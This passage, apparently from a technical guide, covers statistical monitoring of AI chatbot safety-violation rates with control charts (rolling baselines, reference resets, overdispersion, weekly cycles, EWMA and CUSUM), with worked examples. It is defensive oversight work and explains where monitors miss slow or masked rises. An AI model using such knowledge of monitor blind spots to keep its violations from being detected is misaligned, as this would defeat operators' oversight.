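| Fixed reference | This week's count with an approved baseline period | Drift, lasting shifts and small increases that add up |
| Absolute ceiling | This week's corrected rate with a limit set by policy | Rates that are unacceptable whatever their history |

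The rolling rule can adapt to harmless changes because the other two checks don't. Some methods ignore slow change on purpose. For example, a dissertation by Abbas studies charts for data whose normal level varies slowly. The charts split a moving window in two and test for a jump between the halves. False alarms from all three checks count toward the same monthly budget, but weekly checks add few.

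### Resetting the reference

A fixed reference eventually goes out of date, and an operator who never resets it loses sensitivity. Hate in ChatGPT fell from 38.0 with GPT-5.1 to 17.8 with GPT-5.2. If the reference had stayed at 38.0, the return to 39.0 with GPT-5.4 would have looked normal.

Resetting the limits too soon can cause false alarms. NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Making data count* (2019), a guide for English hospitals, demonstrates this with dice. The first 15 points were ordinary rolls, and the next 12 were rolls with 20 added. Recalculating the limits from only the first four of the higher points left three later points outside them, although all 12 were generated the same way.

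The guide recommends recalculating only if the data show a significant change, the team can identify a real cause, and the change has lasted. NHS Education for Scotland's *SPC charts* similarly advises holding the baseline fixed until there is enough evidence of a sustained change. *Application of Statistical Process Control Charts Rules, An Art or Science?* (Bahuleyan, 2025) reports advice from two members of the NHS England team that there is no formula for how long to wait, but that at least eight points is a good rule of thumb and 15 to 20 is ideal. In the running example, 15 days at a rate of 39 would give about 585 violations, enough to estimate the new rate to within about 4%.

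These conditions aren't enough for a safety rule. A new model that doubles the hate rate meets all of them, because the rise is significant, its cause is known, and it lasts. Resetting the reference would stop the alerts without anyone having decided that the new rate is acceptable. A reset to a higher level should also need approval from someone with the authority to withdraw the release, and the new level should be below the ceiling. A reset to a lower level needs only enough data, since it makes the check stricter.

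In *Your control chart might be hiding a process shift right now*, an article from the statistics software company JMP, Dudley and Michelson (2026) distinguish between changes whose effect is known and changes whose effect is unknown. If the effect is known, the operator can move the limits by that amount at once. This could apply to a grader update, for example, since the operator can measure its effect beforehand. Otherwise, the operator has to collect new data for a while before setting new limits.

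A model release may fall between the two if the operator has a forecast. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues' method forecast 25.1 hate violations and 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 turns, but the actual rates were 39.0 and 35.2. Errors this large make a forecast unsuitable as a permanent reference. It could still serve as a temporary one if the operator approved the release based on it, because an alert would then mean that the model is behaving worse than the operator assumed when approving it.

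Whoever resets the reference should record the date, the old and new values, the number of turns each value is based on, the grader version, the cause of the change, and who accepted it and why. Bahuleyan's interviewees also advise keeping the levels from before and after the reset visible on the chart. If the chart also shows the first reference, the next person to approve an increase can see how much earlier approvals have already added.

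## Ordinary variation: clustered use and cycles

The Poisson limits in the running example assume that every turn has the same small chance of being a violation, regardless of the others. In real traffic, one person may cause several violations in an evening, a prompt that defeats the safeguards may spread on a forum, and people ask for different things on Saturdays. These cause overdispersion, which means more variation between periods than independent random sampling would produce. An operator who ignores it gets false alarms on ordinary days. Simply widening the limits stops them but also hides real changes.

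### Several violations from one source

Suppose an average of four users a day commit five violations each, producing the usual average of 20. If the daily number of such users follows a Poisson distribution, the daily total has a variance of 4 × 5², or 100, and a standard deviation of 10 instead of 4.47. Seven such users produce 35 violations, which is above the usual limit of 33.4. Seven or more are active on about 11% of days, so a false alarm occurs every nine days on average instead of every 372.

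Statisticians call the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of graded turns per user, and ρ is the correlation between two turns from the same user. When violations are rare, ρ is close to the chance that a second turn is a violation given that the first one is. If each user in the example sends ten turns, then for any violating turn, four of the same user's other nine turns are also violations. So ρ is about 0.44 and the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.44, or about 5, which matches the variance of 100.

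Only graded turns count toward m. If the service were a hundred times larger and the operator graded one turn in a hundred, nearly all of the 20 violations in the sample would come from different users, and the design effect would be about 1.04. Clustering by user is therefore mainly a problem for operators who grade most of their traffic.

The plain average of m is too low for the formula when some users are much more active than others. The correct figure is the sum of each user's squared turn count divided by the total number of turns. If 9,000 users send 5 turns each and 1,000 send 55, the average is 10, but the correct figure is 32.5. Real use is very uneven. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) found a heavy-tailed distribution of active days per user on Microsoft's Bing Copilot. People who used it on more days also held more conversations per day.

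Users who share a prompt form one cluster. Hicke and Tomlinson found huge spikes in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, caused by many prompts with identical templates for tasks such as translation. Even harmless templated prompts distort a violation rate. If 50,000 of these prompts are added to 100,000 ordinary turns, the rate falls from 20 per 100,000 to 13.3, and a doubling of violations among the ordinary turns would raise it to only 26.7. An operator can avoid this by grouping near-identical prompts and tracking them separately.

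News and deadlines affect many users on the same day, so sampling a small share of traffic doesn't remove the resulting spikes. Anthropic's June Economic Index report (2026) found that tax conversations with its Claude models were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Tax questions are mostly harmless, but an election or a violent attack could cause a similar spike in topics closer to a safety rule.

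### Why large samples make the limits too tight

When an event changes the rate for everyone, the cluster is the whole day. The beta-binomial model describes this in two steps. First, the day's true rate is drawn at random from a beta distribution, a flexible distribution for values between 0 and 1, with parameters a and b. Then the violations among that day's n graded turns follow a binomial distribution with that rate. The variance of the count is

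nμ(1 − μ)[1 + (n − 1)ρ], with μ = a/(a + b) and ρ = 1/(a + b + 1)

This is the binomial variance multiplied by a design effect with n in place of m. The design effect therefore grows with the number of turns the operator grades.

Suppose the true rate averages 20 per 100,000, with a day-to-day standard deviation of 10% of that average. This corresponds to a = 100 and b = 499,900, so ρ is only 0.000002. The table shows how this variation affects a three-sigma Poisson limit.

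| Graded turns a day | Expected violations | Standard deviation from sampling alone | Actual standard deviation | Days with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 20 | 22% of the rate | 24% | 0.6% |
| 1 million | 200 | 7.1% | 12% | 5% |
| 10 million | 2,000 | 2.2% | 10% | 25% |

At 100,000 turns, the extra variation barely matters because sampling noise is so large. At 10 million turns, an ordinary 10% swing is 4.5 sampling standard deviations, and the rule raises a false alarm every fourth day. A limit based on the actual standard deviation would be about 2,615 violations instead of 2,134.

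Earlier calculations showed that more data reduces both false alarms and delay, but this benefit is limited. If the rate normally varies with a standard deviation of 10%, a 25% rise is at most 2.5 standard deviations on a single day, however many turns the operator grades. Beyond about a million turns a day, explaining the variation helps more than grading more turns.

The operator can check for overdispersion by dividing the variance of the daily counts by their mean. Independent violations give a ratio near 1. Over 28 days, the ratio exceeds 1.49 by chance only 5% of the time if the number of graded turns is about the same each day.

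### Laney's p′ chart

A simple remedy is to measure the extra variation and multiply the limits by it. Laney, in *P-Charts and U-Charts Work (But Only Sometimes)*, describes the familiar symptom of limits that "hug" the mean while the points lie all over the place. The traditional answer was to estimate the spread directly from the plotted rates, but this gives every day the same limit even if the sample sizes differ. Laney's p′ chart (pronounced "p prime") keeps a separate limit for each sample size. With x_i as the rate on day i, n_i as the number of graded turns and m now standing for the baseline rate again, the steps are:

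1. Convert each day's rate to a standardized value, z_i = (x_i − m) / √[m(1 − m)/n_i].
2. Take the absolute difference between each z and the one before it. These differences are the moving ranges.
3. Divide the average moving range by 1.128, the average for independent normal values with a standard deviation of 1. The result is σ_z.
4. Set today's limit at m + k·σ_z·√[m(1 − m)/n].

If sampling explains all the variation, σ_z is close to 1 and the limit hardly changes.

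*Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups*, a chapter of an online book on control charts, uses 20 weeks of data from major emergency departments in the UK's National Health Service. The departments had about 280,000 patients a week and saw 95.3% of them within four hours. The ordinary three-sigma limits are 0.12 percentage points either side of that figure, and 16 of the 20 weeks fall outside them. The formula above gives a σ_z of 10.6, which widens the limits to 1.3 points either side, and every week then falls within them.

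A sudden lasting jump affects only one moving range, so it inflates σ_z much less than it inflates the standard deviation of a rolling baseline. With 28 days of data, σ_z has a standard error of about 17%. As with the binomial floor, an operator should probably not let σ_z go below 1. The chart also doesn't show what causes the variation it measures. If half of that variation comes from a weekly cycle, the operator does better to remove the cycle before calculating σ_z.

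### When one day resembles the next

Moving ranges work well if the extra variation is independent from day to day. But a news story can last a week, and someone who finds a working jailbreak tends to come back. Each day's rate is then related to the previous day's, which statisticians call autocorrelation.

Autocorrelation makes consecutive days more alike than days picked at random from the series. If the correlation between consecutive days is 0.5, a standard deviation estimated from moving ranges is about 29% too low. A limit set at three of these standard deviations is then only about 2.1 true standard deviations from the mean, and it produces false alarms on about one day in 59. The baseline mean is also less certain, because 28 such days give about as much information about it as nine independent days.

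The operator can check this by correlating each day's rate with the previous day's. With eight weeks of data, a correlation above about 0.27 is unlikely to be due to chance. Using the ordinary standard deviation of a long, quiet reference period avoids most of the underestimate.

Another option is to predict today's rate partly from yesterday's. The disease surveillance system in *Code-based Syndromic Surveillance for Influenzalike Illness* similarly combines a regression with a weighted average of recent days. For a safety rule, predicting from recent days has the same drawback as a short rolling baseline, because the second day of a harmful rise would look normal after the first.

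### Variation within one model's deployment

Williams and colleagues provide the best public evidence on ordinary variation in violation rates. Using weekly rates for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, they found that the rate for the median ChatGPT category varied more within a deployment than between neighboring models. An operator therefore can't assume that the violation rate is stable just because the model name hasn't changed.

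This finding doesn't show how much the rate varies when nothing has changed, because OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during the deployments. Sampling noise probably also adds a lot of variation. The GPT-5 data contain about 200,000 conversations over 14 weeks, or roughly 14,000 a week. At that volume, a category with a rate of 20 per 100,000 would have about three violations a week, with a standard deviation of nearly 60% of the mean. An operator should therefore measure normal variation between known updates rather than take a value from this study.

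The study also provides a rough estimate of how much a change in users' requests can affect violation rates. The researchers ran GPT-5.4 in the same simulation on conversations from the GPT-5.2 period and from its own period, so only the conversations differed. Across the 20 categories, the violation rate differed by at most about 2.5-fold. Some of this may come from the earlier replies in those conversations, which a different model had written, but it suggests that a new mix of requests can more than double a rate without any change in the model.

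### Daily, weekly and yearly cycles in chatbot use

Part of this change in requests repeats on a schedule. Anthropic's June report found that personal use made up about 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Business emails and slide decks were less common at weekends, while emotional support, medical questions and investment advice were more common. Use of Microsoft's Copilot follows a similar weekly pattern. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 37.5 million conversations from January to September 2025 and found more programming than games on weekdays and the reverse at weekends.

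The topics people ask about also follow a daily cycle. Recipe requests to Claude at 6 p.m. were 2.3 times their average share, and requests for sleep advice peaked around 5 a.m. On Copilot, religion and philosophy ranked higher at night. A rule that checks full 24-hour days averages this cycle out, but an hourly check should compare each hour with the same hour on earlier days.

The evidence for an effect of school terms is less direct but fairly consistent. Language learning and science became less common topics on Copilot in the summer. *From Search to GenAI Queries* (Ben-Zion, Michaeli and Finkelstein, 2026) found that US searches for ChatGPT within Google's science category followed the academic calendar in 2024–2025. *Using AI-based Learning Assistants in Higher Education* (2026) found that students in different subjects used a university's AI tutor in similar weekly and daily patterns,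 which suggests that general study routines drive the cycle.

A March report from Anthropic (2026) found that coursework fell from 19% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 to 12% in February 2026, partly because of winter breaks. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the report puts the drop at 12 percentage points in countries where students were on break and 5 points where terms were in session. The 7-point difference is a reasonable estimate of the break's effect. The 5-point drop must have other causes, such as the many casual users who joined around that time.

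Over longer periods, the arrival of new users can also look like a change in behavior. Hicke and Tomlinson followed about 12,000 Copilot users over six months in 2024. Simple information lookups fell from 62% to 49% of all conversations, but individual users changed very little. Changes in the whole population were about three times as large as changes within individuals, mainly because newer users differed from earlier ones.

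These studies show that the requests change, but none of them measured violations by weekday or season. An operator has to find out whether the violation rate changes with the requests.

### What a weekly cycle does to the seven-day rule

Suppose the violation rate is 20 per 100,000 turns on weekdays and 30 on weekends, and the operator grades 100,000 turns every day. A seven-day window always contains five weekdays and two weekend days, so its mean is 22.9. The difference between weekday and weekend rates adds 23.8 to the variance, roughly doubling it to 46.7. The standard deviation is therefore 6.8, and the three-sigma limit is about 43 on every day of the week.

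If the weekday rate doubles to 40, the count exceeds this limit on only about 28% of days, even before any of the higher days enter the baseline. With the weekday limit of 33.4, the chance would be 85%. False alarms also fall mostly on weekends, because an ordinary weekend day exceeds 43 about 1% of the time and an ordinary weekday almost never does.

Using the binomial standard deviation lowers the limit to about 38, but then roughly one ordinary weekend day in 15 triggers an alert. The problem is the mean, which is too high for weekdays and too low for weekends.

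### Comparing each day with similar days

The most direct remedy is to compare a Tuesday with earlier Tuesdays. But four weeks of data contain only four Tuesdays, and a standard deviation from four values is so unreliable that the corrected k would be 10.3. It is better to take only the mean from the four Tuesdays and use the Poisson standard deviation, multiplied by σ_z if the counts are overdispersed. Without overdispersion, the limit is

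20 + 3√(20 + 20/4) = 35

The 20/4 allows for the error in a mean based on four days. This limit catches about three-quarters of weekday doublings on the first day.

Keeping a separate baseline for each weekday wastes data if Monday to Friday are alike. Tokars and colleagues instead split their baselines into weekdays and weekends, so a seven-day weekday baseline contained the seven most recent weekdays. With eight weeks of data, this gives 40 weekdays and 16 weekend days, and the limits in the example are 33.6 and 46.9. The chance of detecting a doubling on a weekday returns to about 85%.

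The split isn't always worthwhile. In *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection*, which used New York City emergency visits, the split made little difference to prediction errors, and the researchers left it out. This may be because emergency visits vary little by day of the week. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* found small weekday effects for emergency departments in England, while some telephone and out-of-hours services received nearly twice as many reports at weekends. Four weeks of data are enough to test for a cycle as large as the one in the example, because the difference of 10 violations has a standard error of 2.2.

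### Seasonal decomposition

STL, short for "seasonal-trend decomposition using loess", separates a series into a slow trend, a repeating cycle and a remainder. Loess smooths data by fitting a simple curve to nearby points. To find a weekly cycle, STL smooths the Monday values as a separate series, then the Tuesday values, and so on. It subtracts the resulting pattern, smooths what is left to get the trend, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. A robust version gives unusual days less weight. The operator sets the alert on the remainder.

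If weekends raise the rate by a percentage rather than a fixed amount, the operator should take logarithms of the rate before running STL. The decomposition should use data only through yesterday, and the operator should then extend the pattern and trend to today. Including today's count would pull the smoothed trend toward it and hide part of a rise. Even so, the trend will gradually absorb a lasting increase, so the operator still needs the check against a fixed reference.

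STL needs at least two full cycles of data, which means two weeks for a weekly pattern and two years for a yearly one. Two Mondays give a very noisy estimate of a normal Monday, so eight weeks is a more sensible minimum for a weekly pattern.

### Regression with calendar terms

Regression can handle holidays, which don't fall on a regular cycle. A suitable model for the expected count μ_t on day t is

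log μ_t = log n_t + β₀ + β₁·weekend_t + β₂·holiday_t

The weekend and holiday terms are 1 on those days and 0 on others, and log n_t allows for the number of turns graded. In the example, β₁ is log 1.5, or 0.41, since weekends raise the rate by half. The model lets the variance be φμ_t instead of μ_t, where φ measures the overdispersion and is at least 1. The limit for today is then

μ̂_t + k√(φμ̂_t + Var(μ̂_t))

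where μ̂_t is the predicted count and Var(μ̂_t) is the uncertainty in that prediction.

An operator should choose terms based on how people behave, not on the official calendar. *CESNET-TimeSeries26* (2026) fitted a regression of this kind to traffic on an academic network. Weekends and public holidays had indistinguishable effects, so one term could have covered both. Exam periods reduced traffic much less than the summer recess. The calendar and a trend together explained only 44% of the daily variance, so an operator still needs an estimate of φ after adjusting for them.

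The days around a holiday may need their own terms in the model. The influenza surveillance system mentioned earlier treats days after clinic closures separately, because patients who waited would otherwise cause a false alarm. *Modeling emergency department visit patterns for infectious disease complaints* adjusts for weekday, season and long-term change before looking for anomalies. But a long-term trend term is risky for safety monitoring, because it makes a slow, harmful rise part of the expected rate.

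A model can also include terms for known changes in measurement. German reports of campylobacter, a gut infection, rose during a 2011 outbreak of a different disease. Doctors were testing more, so Salmon and colleagues added a term for those weeks. An operator could do the same for a week in which a grader malfunctioned.

Eight weeks of data are enough to estimate a weekend effect. Each holiday occurs only once a year, so its effect takes several years to estimate well.

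### The Farrington algorithm

Public health agencies in Europe developed a regression method that works for hundreds of diseases without separate tuning for each. Paddy Farrington and colleagues published it in 1996, and Angela Noufaily and colleagues revised it in 2012. The method normally uses weekly counts.

To judge the current week, the original version takes the same calendar week in each of the last b years, along with the w weeks on either side. With b = 4 and w = 3, as in an example from Salmon and colleagues, this gives 4 × 7, or 28, past values. The algorithm then works as follows:

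1. Fit a regression with variance φμ to the past counts. Include a trend only if it is statistically significant and the data cover more than three years.
2. Find past weeks that were unusually high compared with the fit, give them less weight and fit the model again. This keeps old outbreaks from raising the limit.
3. Predict the current week's count and calculate an upper limit, allowing for both overdispersion and error in the prediction.
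4. Raise an alert if the count is above the limit.

Using only matching weeks handles the yearly cycle but discards most of the data. The revised version uses all weeks outside a 26-week guard gap and divides each year into ten periods with separate seasonal levels. The original cutoff for giving extreme weeks less weight removed so much normal variation that the limits became too low, so the revised version sets that cutoff much higher. It calculates the limit from the negative binomial distribution, a version of the Poisson with extra variance, instead of a normal approximation. On German salmonella data from 2011, the revised version gave fewer alerts than the original and still caught the summer outbreak.

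An AI operator will rarely have four years of comparable data, or even comparable data from before the last two model releases. But parts of the method work with much less history. An operator could fit the weekday regression to the last eight weeks, give past incidents less weight and use a guard gap of a few days. Automatically giving high days less weight can keep the limit too low, as can leaving out days that raised alerts.

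### Standardizing to a fixed mix of uses

The methods above remove cycles without explaining them. Suppose instead that the operator knows what each turn is for. In the example, let 10% of weekday turns and 20% of weekend turns be sensitive uses, such as romantic role-play or emotional support. These have 110 violations per 100,000 turns, and all other turns have 10. The overall rates are then

weekday: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 110 = 20

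weekend: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 110 = 30

The model behaves the same way every day, and only the mix of requests changes. To remove the effect of the mix, the operator calculates the violation rate for each use and combines the rates with fixed weights, here the weekday shares of 0.9 and 0.1. The standardized rate is then 20 on all seven days. If the model becomes worse at handling sensitive requests, the standardized rate rises by the same amount on a Saturday as on a Tuesday.

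A broad division into work and personal use would not explain a cycle this large. Even if every violation came from personal use, the increase in its share from 35% to 50% would raise the overall rate by only 43%. The groups need to separate the requests that lead to violations from the rest. But with too many groups, some contain only a few turns, and one violation in a small group with a large weight can shift the total. The classifier that assigns the groups must also stay the same, for the same reasons as the grader.

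Standardizing can hide real harm. If sensitive uses rose permanently to 20% of all turns, the standardized rate would stay at 20 while users received 50% more violations. A news story may also attract many people looking for ways to misuse the system. The operator therefore needs the standardized rate to judge the model and the raw rate to check against the absolute ceiling.

Replaying a fixed set of stored prompts every week under the current settings tests the model more directly. If the violation rate on those prompts rises, the model, its system prompt or its safeguards have probably changed. If only the live rate rises, a change in the requests is the more likely cause. The stored set doesn't test how the model handles new uses that people find after the set was collected.

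### Products with less than a year of data

The methods differ greatly in how much history they need:

| Method | What it removes | History needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-weekday baseline | Weekly cycle | 4 to 8 weeks | Few days in each baseline |
| STL | Weekly cycle and slow trend | 8 weeks, or at least 2 years for a yearly cycle | Trend absorbs lasting rises |
| Calendar regression | Weekly cycle and holidays | 8 weeks, or several years for individual holidays | Operator must choose the right terms |
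| Farrington, either version | Yearly cycle and past outbreaks | Several years | Models change too often |
| Fixed mix of uses | Any cycle in the measured uses | About 4 weeks, with each turn classified by use | Hides growth in risky uses |

A new product can start using separate weekday and weekend means after about four weeks. Public holidays can count as weekend days until the data show otherwise. Standardizing is the most useful method for school terms, because it uses today's mix of requests and doesn't need last year's.

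Another check is to compare countries with different school calendars. If the violation rate rises by 30% where schools have closed and by 5% where they are open, the calendar probably explains most of the rise. If it rises by 30% in both groups, the cause is more likely to be the model, the grader or a worldwide event.

Nobody knows what is normal in a system's first December or summer. The operator can mark the dates in advance, keep the usual limit and have someone read the flagged replies before treating an alert as an incident. Raising the limit for the whole period would hide a real problem for weeks.

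One year of data can't separate seasonal effects from other changes, because the first December may coincide with a new model and rapid growth. AI researcher François Chollet told Fortune (2023) that seasonal dips appear only in mature apps, because rapid adoption hides them in younger ones. An operator may therefore see no summer effect in the first year and a clear one in the second, even if the model hasn't changed.

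## Control charts with a fixed reference

The weekly comparison with an approved reference, recommended earlier for catching drift, is a basic control chart. More advanced charts also add up evidence over several days, which helps most with detecting small, lasting rises. In the running example, when violations rise from 20 to 25 a day, adding up evidence cuts the average detection time from about 20 days to about a week without making false alarms more frequent.

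### Two phases

A control chart is used in two phases. In Phase I, the operator takes a stretch of past data, checks that the process was stable and estimates its normal level. In Phase II, the operator holds those estimates constant and compares each new day with them. Woodall explains in *The Use of Control Charts in Health-Care and Public-Health Surveillance* that statisticians judge Phase I by the chance of any signal in the whole stretch and Phase II by the run length.

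Suppose the operator has 28 days of data averaging 20 violations a day. The chance that at least one ordinary day in 28 reaches the alert level of 34 is about 7%, so a single high day is weak evidence of a problem. As with a rolling baseline, the operator should remove that day from the baseline data only after finding a cause. Very low days need the same check, because a logging fault may have lost some violations. A lasting shift in the middle of the period distorts the baseline more than one odd day does, because the mean then matches neither the earlier level nor the later one. Woodall recommends changepoint methods for finding such shifts in past data.

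Sometimes nobody knows which data are in control. In *Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations*, Mathieu, Lefèvre and colleagues (2021) studied daily sunspot counts from 278 observatories, all of which probably had errors. They compared each observatory with the network median and used the 119 most stable ones as their reference. Their chart flagged a severe downward trend at a Japanese observatory around 1998. The counts had fallen because the observatory switched from counting by eye to automatic counts from a digital camera, which missed small spots. Changing graders can similarly shift an AI system's measured violation rate even if its behavior stays the same.

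### The p chart and the u chart

The p chart is for units that either break the rule or don't, such as single turns. Let p₀ be the number of violations in the reference period divided by the number of turns graded in it, and n_t the number of turns graded today. The limits are

p₀ ± 3√[ p₀(1 − p₀)/n_t ]

The u chart is for units that can contain several violations, such as conversations. If u₀ is the average number of violations per unit in the reference period and n_t is now the number of units graded, the limits are

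u₀ ± 3√(u₀/n_t)

When violations are rare, the two charts give nearly the same limits. With 20 violations a day in 100,000 turns and 25,000 conversations, both upper limits are 33.4 violations. However, violations in the same conversation often depend on each other, while the u chart's limits are calculated as if they were independent, so the u chart may need wider limits, such as Laney's.

These charts keep the mean at p₀ until someone approves a new reference, and the p chart calculates the standard deviation from p₀ and n_t. The rolling k-sigma rule instead recalculates the mean every day and estimates the standard deviation from the scatter of recent days. A rise in the violation rate therefore raises the limit under the rolling rule, but not in these charts.

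Like the earlier limit for incomplete days, the p chart's limit changes with the number of graded turns. The SAS manual *PCHART Statement* shows how to replace the varying limits with a single one when sample sizes are similar, but advises care in reading the result. Since software can calculate the exact limit for each day, an operator has little reason to use a single limit.

### The EWMA chart

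A p chart judges each day separately, so five slightly high days in a row count for no more than one. The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart combines them. It plots

z_t = v·x_t + (1 − v)·z_{t−1}

where x_t is today's count, z₀ is the reference mean λ₀, and v is a weight between 0 and 1. (Textbooks usually call this weight λ.) With v = 0.2, today's count gets a weight of 20%, yesterday's 16%, and the day before that 12.8%. With v = 1 only today counts, and the chart becomes an ordinary chart of daily counts, as *Control Charts for Poisson Counts based on the Stein-Chen Identity* (2023) points out.

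If days are independent with variance σ², the variance of z_t is σ² times the sum of the squared weights:

Var(z_t) = σ² · v/(2 − v) · [1 − (1 − v)^(2t)]

The term in square brackets soon approaches 1, so for v = 0.2 the standard deviation of z_t settles at σ/3, or 1.49 in the running example. The upper limit is λ₀ + L√Var(z_t), where L is a multiplier like k. Successive values of z_t share most of their data, so L = 3 gives fewer false alarms than k = 3. An L of about 2.7 gives roughly as many false alarms as k = 3 and puts the limit at 24.0.

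The EWMA chart compares a moving average of recent rates with a fixed reference, whereas the k-sigma rule uses the recent average as a rolling baseline for today's rate.

A period of low violation rates can delay the EWMA's response. If the rate jumps to 25 when z is at 20, the expected value of z reaches 24.0 after about seven days. If the rate and z had both fallen to 15 before the jump, the expected value would take about ten days to reach 24.0. A one-sided version avoids this extra delay by counting only upward deviations. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) uses this version to monitor the errors of prediction models.

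### The CUSUM chart

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up how far each day's count exceeds a reference value r:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − r)

The sum S_t starts at S₀ = 0, and the chart raises an alert when it reaches a limit h. The reference value lies between the normal rate λ₀ and a higher rate λ₁ that the operator wants to detect quickly, so the sum tends to fall at λ₀ and grow at λ₁. Because the sum can't fall below zero, a long quiet spell doesn't offset a later rise.

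The best r comes from asking how much more likely today's count is under λ₁ than under λ₀. Dividing one Poisson probability by the other cancels the factorials and leaves

e^(−(λ₁ − λ₀)) · (λ₁/λ₀)^x

The logarithm of this ratio is the evidence from one day, and the evidence from independent days adds up:

x(ln λ₁ − ln λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀)

This is positive when x is greater than

r = (λ₁ − λ₀) / (ln λ₁ − ln λ₀)

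Each day the CUSUM adds x − r, which is the evidence divided by the constant ln λ₁ − ln λ₀. For a rise from 20 to 25, r = 5/0.2231, or 22.4. If the number of graded turns varies, r should vary in proportion, so r is 15.7 on a day with 70,000 graded turns.

*Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (Steiner, Cook and colleagues, 2000) cites a 1986 proof that, of all schemes with the same ARL0, these log-likelihood scores give the shortest ARL1 for a change to exactly λ₁. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) adds that a CUSUM's average delay is longest when the sum is at zero as the change begins. The usual ARL1 assumes this starting point, so it is the worst-case average delay.

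The next table shows ten days of the running example, with r = 22.4 and h = 18.4. The true rate rises from 20 to 25 on day 4. The last column gives the EWMA with v = 0.2 and a limit of 24.0.

| Day | Violations | Violations − r | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | −4.4 | 0 | 19.6 |
| 2 | 23 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 20.3 |
| 3 | 21 | −1.4 | 0 | 20.4 |
| 4 | 26 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 21.5 |
| 5 | 24 | 1.6 | 5.2 | 22.0 |
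| 6 | 29 | 6.6 | 11.8 | 23.4 |
| 7 | 22 | −0.4 | 11.4 | 23.1 |
| 8 | 27 | 4.6 | 16.0 | 23.9 |
| 9 | 24 | 1.6 | 17.6 | 23.9 |
| 10 | 28 | 5.6 | 23.2 | 24.7 |

Both charts raise an alert on day 10, although no single day comes near the three-sigma limit of 33.4. The CUSUM also gives a rough idea of when the rise began and how large it is. The sum was last at zero on day 3 and grew by 23.2 over the next seven days, or 3.3 a day. Adding 3.3 to r gives an estimated rate of 25.7.

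A severe incident can keep a CUSUM above its limit long after the rate has returned to normal. One day with 200 violations would push the sum to about 178, and at the normal rate the sum would take over two months to fall back below the limit of 18.4. Mathieu and colleagues cap their sum at 2h, which would shorten the wait to about eight days. An operator can also reset the sum to zero once the team has dealt with the incident.

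### Choosing h

As with k, a higher h gives fewer false alarms and longer delays, so the operator chooses the ARL0 first and then finds the h that produces it.

Siegmund's approximation gives a quick estimate. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) uses it because it is simple. Let Δ be the true rate minus r, in standard deviations, and let b = h/σ + 1.166. Then

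ARL ≈ (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²)

With h = 18.4 and σ = 4.47, b is 5.28. At the normal rate, Δ is −0.537 and the formula gives an ARL0 of about 490 days. At a rate of 25, Δ is 0.581 and ARL1 is 7.6 days. The formula assumes normally distributed data, but Poisson counts have a longer upper tail. Adapting the formula to Poisson counts lowers the estimated ARL0 to about 370 days and barely changes ARL1.

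A Markov chain gives an exact answer if the sum can take only a limited number of values. Take a category with one expected violation a day, r = 2 and h = 3. The sum can then be only 0, 1 or 2 before an alert, and the Poisson distribution gives the chance of each move:

| Sum today | 0 tomorrow | 1 tomorrow | 2 tomorrow | Alert tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0% | 6.1% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 73.6% | 18.4% | 6.1% | 1.9% |
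| 2 | 36.8% | 36.8% | 18.4% | 8.0% |

Let a₀, a₁ and a₂ be the average waits for an alert from each starting value. From zero, one day passes and the wait then continues from wherever the sum lands:

a₀ = 1 + 0.920a₀ + 0.061a₁ + 0.015a₂

The other two rows give similar equations. Solving all three with unrounded probabilities gives a₀ = 152 days, which is the ARL0. If the rate triples to three a day, the same method gives an ARL1 of 3.4 days.

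In the running example, multiplying everything by 5 makes the sum a whole number. Each day then adds 5x − 112, the limit is 92, and a computer can solve the 92 equations at once. Steiner and colleagues use the same method in their surgical chart, multiplying the scores by 60 and rounding them.

Simulation is slower but works for any kind of data:

1. Pick a trial value of h.
2. Draw daily counts from the in-control distribution until the CUSUM raises an alert, and record how many days it took.
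3. Repeat this 10,000 times and average the results.
4. Raise h if the average is below the target ARL0, lower it if the average is above, and repeat.

For an ARL0 of 370 days, 10,000 runs give a standard error of about 4 days.

If counts are correlated from day to day, the simulation should draw blocks of consecutive days from the reference data instead of independent counts. Mathieu and colleagues used 54-day blocks for sunspot data, because the same sunspots can remain visible for weeks and the researchers had smoothed the data over a year. They needed a limit of 19 standard deviations to get an ARL0 of 200. Siegmund's approximation, which assumes independent days, would have given a limit near 3.

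Woodall advises against choosing h from the error probabilities of an ordinary statistical test, because a chart that runs long enough is certain to raise a false alarm. NIST's workshops found few standards for monitoring AI systems, but CUSUM charts have an international standard, ISO's *Control charts* (2021), which covers counts as well as measurements.

### Delays at the same false alarm frequency

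The following table compares the two charts at an ARL0 of about 370 days. The figures for the three-sigma limit are exact, and those for the CUSUM are approximate.

| True rate per 100,000 | Fixed three-sigma limit | CUSUM with r = 22.4 and h = 18.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (no change) | 372 days | 370 days |
| 22 | 95 days | 35 days |
| 25 | 20 days | 7.5 days |
| 30 | 3.9 days | 3.1 days |
| 40 | 1.2 days | 1.6 days |

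The CUSUM is much faster for small rises and slightly slower for a doubling. An EWMA chart with v = 0.2 and L = 2.7 should detect the rise to 25 in about the same time as the CUSUM.

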